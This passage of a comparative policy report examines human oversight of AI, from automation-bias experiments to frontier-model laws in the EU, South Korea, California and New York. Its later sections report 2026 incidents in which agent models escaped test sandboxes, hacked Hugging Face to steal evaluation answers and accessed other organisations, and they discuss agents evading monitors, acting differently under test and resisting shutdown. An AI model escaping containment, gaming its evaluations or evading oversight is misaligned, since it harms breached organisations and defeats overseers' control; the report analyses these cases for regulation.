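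| California, from January 2027 | Nobody, if the exception for job assessments applies; otherwise possibly an appeal reviewer | After the decision, if there is an appeal | Notice before use and an explanation on request, unless the retailer claims human involvement | Fines for each violation |
| Japan | Nobody; the guidelines advise the retailer to consider human judgment | At suitable points | Reasonable information, where technically possible | None, though the government can investigate and advise |

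The recruiter's record of 98 unchanged lists may show poor oversight in the EU, make the tool high-impact in South Korea, support a presumption of influence in Colorado and rule out an exemption in California. Yet none of the rules clearly requires the retailer to count how often its recruiter disagrees with the software. Logs kept under the EU rules may record what the software recommended but not what the recruiter did next. Colorado's draft requires records of the reviews that applicants request, which cover only people who appeal.

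## Does human oversight work where the text has survived?

A law can require the retailer to put a trained recruiter in charge of its hiring software, but it can't guarantee that the recruiter will be good at spotting bad rankings. Oversight rules depend on a competent person with enough authority noticing a machine's mistakes and correcting them. Researchers have tested how well doctors, recruiters and others do this, and people often do it less well than the rules need them to.

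### Forty-one policies and little evidence

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

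Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight protects anyone, and argued that most of the evidence suggests it doesn't. Some reviewers approve everything, but Green argued that even giving officials real discretion does not reliably help, because people are bad at judging which outputs are wrong. Police in London believed that facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. Explaining an output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

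Requiring oversight that fails may do harm, because it makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame to whoever was operating it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would replace human oversight as the main safeguard with "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Developers would test lay people first, then the officials who will do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. The agency would then keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm. These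 requirements would be hard to meet in a country with few experts to review such reports, and they would not cover the retailer because Green designed them for governments.

Green's evidence also includes an exception. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child welfare tool malfunctioned and displayed wrong risk scores. Staff overrode many of them, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike a recruiter who looks only at a ranking, the staff had other information about each family.

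### Two hundred knees

Medicine is a good place to study oversight because a later operation can show which diagnosis was correct. Researchers at a Beijing hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to read scans of 200 knees and decide whether a ligament had torn. Each clinician read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once without help and once with an AI's diagnosis and confidence level. Beforehand, the researchers showed them examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the AI completely, especially when its confidence was low.

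With the AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. But in 132 of the 8,000 readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI followed its wrong answer. Those cases made up 45.5% of the 290 errors made with the AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) treats that percentage as an example of the failure of Article 14's clause on automation bias. However, the clinicians had made about 1,000 errors without the AI, and it helped them correct 833 wrong diagnoses.

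The same numbers show that oversight worked. The AI alone was right about 91% of the time, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis about two-thirds of the time. Expertise helped, as the AI misled each specialist 1.6 times on average and each clinician from outside sports medicine 4.5 times. The clinicians were looking for a single injury and had no patients in front of them. Two of the researchers worked for an AI company.

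The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to below 50%. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and few hospitals would buy one that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how far people will follow bad advice than of how often they do so at work.

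### Can recruiters correct a biased machine?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran an experiment closer to the retailer's case. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each pair for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

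The professionals gave the generic AI about as much weight as the fair one, though good overseers would have resisted the generic AI more. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans, while those who saw the generic AI's grades discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. They ignored much of its useful advice and still took on some of its bias. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, and Article 14 does not mention it.

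Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for managing a warehouse. Nobody had to defend a choice to a rejected applicant either, and a recruiter who expected to explain each decision might have taken more care.

### Does it help to be aware of the bias?

Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that awareness is the right target. Providers may treat the clause as a duty to print a warning. The clause also addresses the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload. If the retailer halved the number of applications its recruiter had to check, it might reduce the bias without making the recruiter more aware of it.

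The experiments give some support to these doubts. The knee researchers had warned their clinicians about low-confidence diagnoses, but the AI misled them most on those diagnoses. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, who all knew that the AI made mistakes but denied that it had misled them. Gaudeul and colleagues told the professionals which AI took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as the fair one. However, neither experiment had a group that got no warning, so the results might have been even worse without the warnings.

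Longer training may do more to reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to it. The academy selects its students, though, so training may not explain the whole difference. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If knowledge caused this pattern, a one-hour course could make a novice overseer worse by leading them to rely too much on AI.

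Much of the literature recommends remedies without testing them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that reviews of the subject mostly present training, explanations and human involvement as recommendations or design principles. The measures with better evidence tend to change how people do the task. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, found that how thoroughly people checked an AI's preselection of job applicants affected the quality of their decisions. Green cites experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

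A provider could also hide the outputs most likely to mislead. The knee researchers calculated that withholding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 41.7% of the misleading cases and lost only 3.2% of the corrections. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding helped when the human was more accurate than the model, but that showing everything was better when the model was more accurate.

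There is a case for the weak wording. Nobody yet knows how to remove automation bias from every kind of job, so a duty to eliminate it might be impossible to meet. Pushing overseers to distrust software can also make them reject good advice, which harms the deployer and the people the decision affects. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the clause together with the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, so that providers would have to take measures that reduce the bias. They want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research, because the list of useful measures will change.

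### From checklists to measured performance

An auditor could check the retailer's oversight in an afternoon with a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests possible items: whether someone has told the overseer about over-reliance, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. The retailer could pass on every point even if its recruiter had never caught a mistake. Bauer similarly notes that regulators can see that a company has appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person can do the job.

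The alternative is to have overseers work with the system for a set time and measure how they perform. A fair test needs two rates, because an overseer who rejected every output would catch every error. Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the overseer corrects a share *c* of those errors, and the overseer spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs. Compared with the software alone, oversight then changes accuracy by:

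e × c − (1 − e) × f

In the knee study, the AI was wrong in 9.1% of readings. The clinicians reached the right answer in 67% of those and the wrong answer in 0.7% of the readings the AI got right, so their accuracy was about 6.1 − 0.6 = 5.5 percentage points higher than the AI's. If the AI had been wrong in only 1% of readings and the clinicians had performed at the same rates, the gain would have been roughly zero. The more accurate the software is, the fewer of its correct outputs an overseer can get wrong before oversight stops improving accuracy.

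This helps to explain why, according to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate overall, though there are promising exceptions. The article calls the AI Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve" and warns that a human's presence can make people trust a system more without improving it. But accuracy isn't the only reason to have an overseer, who can also listen to an objection or answer for the result. The formula also counts every error equally, though one missed tumour may matter more than a dozen unnecessary follow-up scans.

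Measuring performance is harder when nobody knows the right answer. Surgery can show whether a ligament was torn, but no comparable check shows whether rejecting a job applicant was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software that selects 30% of women and 40% of men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that the provider in their example treats as fair. The employer might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law sets no fixed threshold. A tester could avoid part of this problem by planting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, since the recruiter should treat both alike.

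The other obstacle is cost, because such tests need people trained in psychology or a similar field, and a company might have to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests using a checklist first and adding experiments where the checklist's results are unclear. That would save small businesses some money, but a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong. Requiring at least one measured test before launch would be safer for the riskiest uses.

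Regulators could also look at results after launch. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, their longer report for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together and giving decision-makers data on their own biases. For the retailer, this would mean recording whom the software recommended, whom the recruiter invited and how the two lists differed by gender or nationality.

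The same records would matter in court. Laux and Ruschemeier expect claimants to depend on expert witnesses to prove automation bias, and these witnesses could check the time stamps of many decisions for signs of inattention.

### Would overseers behave differently in another country?

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. If employees in some countries find it harder to contradict a superior, a duty to give overseers "authority" may achieve less there, even if judges interpret the word the same way. The Allegheny staff sometimes overrode a tool even when they needed a supervisor's approval, but this evidence comes from one office in one country.

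Doctors' fear of liability could also vary between legal systems. 2 Minute Medicine summarises an experiment in which 1,334 people acted as jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist. They were less likely to side with the patient if they learned how often the AI was wrong. A doctor who expects a court to hear those error rates may be more willing to overrule the software. Doctors may have different reasons for following or ignoring the software where professional judges decide such cases or the hospital normally pays.

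The German and Italian professionals each preferred applicants of their own nationality, so overseers in Germany and Italy would make different mistakes with the same software. A provider that tested its oversight measures only on German recruiters would miss the Italians' bias.

Horowitz and Kahn came closest to a wide international test, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, but they studied national security decisions and did not compare legal duties. Comparing Italy with Germany would not help much, because both have civil law and are subject to the AI Act. Comparing the Beijing clinicians with the European recruiters would not help either, because their tasks were too different. There seems to be no experiment that gives overseers in two legal systems the same software and cases, then varies who is liable or what their manager wants. A multinational company that uses one hiring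 tool in Seoul and Stuttgart could run one with its own recruiters. It could plant the same bad rankings in both offices and tell half of the recruiters in each that their manager had already approved the list.

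## Do requirements for controlling the most capable AI survive the move?

Most experiments on human oversight use software that makes a recommendation and waits for a person to act. The most capable AI systems can also work as agents, which write and run code or use websites for hours without supervision. Controlling them is partly a problem of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. A system can be misaligned without malfunctioning. For example, an agent told to score well on a test may find that the quickest way is to break into the computer that holds the answers.

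Nobody can reliably check whether a model is aligned, so instead of simply ordering alignment, a law can require that people are able to stop the system, that its developer tests for loss of control, that someone reports serious incidents, and that outsiders evaluate the model. Loss of control here means that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down a system, or that the system gets around human oversight. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require that people can stop a high-risk system and that its deployer reports serious incidents, but they do not require outside evaluation or testing for loss of control.

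### Why a duty tied to hiring can miss the model

Article 14 applies only to high-risk uses. Suppose two companies buy access to the same model. One builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants, so the tool is high-risk and will need a stop control. The other lets the model write and run code on the company's servers. That use is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 does not apply, even if the model holds passwords to every system the company has. If the model's developer keeps a stronger version for its own research, there is no customer to appoint an overseer and no product for an inspector to examine.

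Other oversight laws have the same gap. Colorado's Act and California's rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions about people, and South Korea's AI Framework Act covers developers that provide their AI to others.

The EU has a separate category for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that lawmakers outside South Korea took up the EU's high-risk category but not this one.

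### Four laws on the most capable models

In the EU, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), though the provider can try to contest this. Under Article 55, providers of such models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control as one of the risks.

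The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises. Companies that sign the code must decide which levels of risk are acceptable. If a model exceeds those levels, they must hold it back, withdraw it or restrict it until they have reduced the risk and assessed it again. They must also give several independent evaluators free access to the model.

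A provider that doesn't sign a code of practice must still comply with Article 55, but can do so another way. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make such a code generally valid. Enforcement will depend on a small staff. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety.

South Korea's ministry set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations after looking at the EU and Californian laws, Asia Business Daily reported. That is ten times the EU's figure. To fall in the Korean category, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of affecting life, safety or fundamental rights widely and significantly. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but fall outside the Korean category.

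Developers above the Korean threshold must manage risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the ministry. Eichen describes further requirements, based partly on the ministry's guidelines: developers update their risk assessments every quarter, use assessors who are independent of the development, business and marketing teams, and report safety incidents, which can include loss of control, within 24 hours. But Schwab and colleagues found no channel in the Act or its decree for reporting serious incidents, so that deadline probably isn't binding. The ministry's notice on carrying out these duties, which BSA wanted postponed, was still a draft in August 2026.

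The sanctions are as weak as those for high-impact AI. Based on the law firm BKL's account of the draft decree, a developer that skipped its risk assessment could be fined only after it also ignored an order to correct the violation.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, started as a stricter bill, but the governor and legislature agreed to amend it to follow California's text closely, so the requirements moved between two common law states within months.

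| | EU | South Korea | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations, rebuttable | 10²⁶ operations and two other conditions | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
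| Testing | Required, including adversarial tests | Risk assessment required, red-team tests in the guidelines | The developer follows its own published plan | Much the same as California |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | Within 24 hours, under the guidelines | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Only in the voluntary code | Not required | Developers disclose whether they used it | Much the same as California |
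| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

None of these laws requires developers to build a stop control into the model. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, but that would not halt copies running inside the company. The Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. California's legislature left this requirement out of the successor bill, so New York had no such clause to copy.

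A threshold based on computing power can still miss leading models that are trained more efficiently when it moves to another legal system. A developer could build such a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the Korean, Californian and New York duties would not apply to it. The EU can designate a model below its threshold as carrying systemic risk, so its rule is less likely to miss these models.

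### What twenty jurisdictions have adopted

Schwab and colleagues studied how far rules for general-purpose AI have spread beyond the countries that build the most capable models. They covered the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They recorded every relevant provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and monitoring, or incident reporting. When they completed a search and found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

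Of the 382 provisions found in 101 documents, only 85, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the 85 and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had none.

The paper counts 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them in binding law. Ninety let organisations assess themselves, and 30 allow for an independent assessor. Only four call for testing whether people can stop or override a system and whether it resists being shut down. Three are in a framework that the Australian state of New South Wales applies to its own agencies, and the fourth is in India's non-binding guidelines.

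Incident reporting was rarer still, with 27 provisions. Outside the EU, no provider in the sample was legally required to report a serious AI incident. No jurisdiction had a binding requirement to report near misses, such as an agent escaping a test without doing damage.

Outside evaluation has spread mainly without enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that can evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit, but cannot order companies to change them.

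The study is inconsistent about South Korea. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but a later section counts Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a requirement. The abstract is probably more accurate, because under Article 30 businesses need only try to have high-impact AI verified or certified.

Countries have hardly borrowed from one another's provisions on loss of control, so the idea of a legal transplant fits them poorly. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales asks about kill switches and limits on self-replication, India calls for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and under the EU's code, companies should not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. These provisions have no common threshold or trigger, so a judge or regulator in one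 place could learn little from how another had applied its rule.

Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete in the counts. They also recorded what documents require, not what companies do. A Japanese expert told them that businesses take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so some of Japan's non-binding provisions may have more effect than binding ones elsewhere.

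A Brussels effect could also make up for some missing laws. Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing arguments. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full documentation only in Europe. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would cost too much. Both can be right about different duties. If a developer makes a model safer to meet EU requirements, customers in Kenya get the safer model too. But the developer can send its incident reports only to EU authorities, in which case Kenya's government would learn nothing from them.

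### Agents that left the test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had broken out of a test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web reported that they did this to steal the answers to their own evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), found that the main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. In a separate case, one of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

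Article 14 would not have applied to either case, even if the high-risk duties had been in force, because capability testing is not a high-risk use. The Korean Act probably would not have applied either, because a company counts as a developer only if it provides its AI to someone, and a version still in testing may not count as provided.

SB 53 comes closest. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so it applies before a release. Large developers must also plan for risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must send summaries of their assessments to the state.

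But California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and breaking into a company's servers normally does neither. A model that deceives its developer to get past controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could dispute both conditions. The Act's other duties therefore apply more clearly to the circumstances of the Hugging Face attack than the reporting rule does to the attack.

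Much of the American response has relied on older law. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions a nonprofit's lawsuit under California's computer crime law and demands for documents from the Federal Trade Commission. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The president's AI task force has recommended a different incentive, easing liability for companies that voluntarily report serious incidents, Electronic Times reported, citing Bloomberg.

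### Does the EU's research exemption cover the escapes?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that this exclusion still applies when an agent escapes from testing. In comments to Euronews that Bot Mutiny quotes, he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat such an agent as having been put into service.

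A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but it doesn't answer Scannell's point about the Act's text. Under the Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and an escape is not a supply. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a better argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act does apply before release in at least one respect, since a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model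 will pass the computing threshold. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for any model already on sale when the company tested it.

The companies might also have a defence based on timing. Both disclosed their incidents in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The duties had applied for a year by then, but the companies could contest a fine for conduct that ended before the Commission could impose one.

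Lawmakers have a good reason to exempt research, because developers have to run dangerous tests to find out whether a model can escape, and a company that fears a fine for every bad result may test less. But a law can leave companies free to run such tests and still require them to contain the model. The AI Office seems to be interested in containment. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office's requests for information cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

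The Commission sent these requests in October, after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. It also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

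If Scannell is right, any country that copies both the EU's rules for models and the research exemption will also copy this gap. A country could avoid the gap by applying its duties from the start of training, as California does.

### Can anyone oversee an autonomous agent?

Kyrychenko and colleagues describe a "human oversight paradox", a conflict between legal demands for human control and the autonomy of AI systems. Griesel and Matschak saw much the same problem in the draft AI Act. The conflict is worst for agents if a person has to approve every step.

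A simple calculation supports part of this claim. Suppose 1,000 agents each take one action a minute, and a person needs ten seconds to check each action. The company would need about 167 people checking constantly, and their attention would fade as it does in other monitoring jobs. The example is plausible, since METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

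However, few laws require approval of every step. Under Article 14, oversight measures must match the system's autonomy and context, so a person can supervise a high-risk agent by setting its limits and stepping in when something goes wrong. India's guidelines reserve human approval for critical actions. A company could let an agent read files freely but require approval before it sends money, deletes data or connects to an outside network. This keeps most of the savings from automation, but someone has to predict which actions are critical. An agent can also do damage through a series of steps that each look routine.

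A company can use other software to monitor the agents and alert a person to unusual behaviour. This makes overseeing many agents manageable, but the person then depends on the monitoring software as a radiologist depends on diagnostic software. It can miss unusual behaviour, and an agent may learn to avoid whatever triggers an alert.

The paradox is therefore a good objection to approving everything, but not to oversight itself. A more serious problem is that every version of oversight assumes the agent will stop when told to. Developers can test this before release by ordering a model to shut down mid-task and checking whether it complies. A failure would be a strong reason not to deploy the model, but a pass would not prove that it always complies, especially if it behaves differently when it detects a test.

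New South Wales requires its agencies to assess whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows deception or self-preservation. This requirement does not apply to developers, but agencies can hardly meet it without their help. A government that hosts no leading AI company could therefore make such a test a condition of buying the software.
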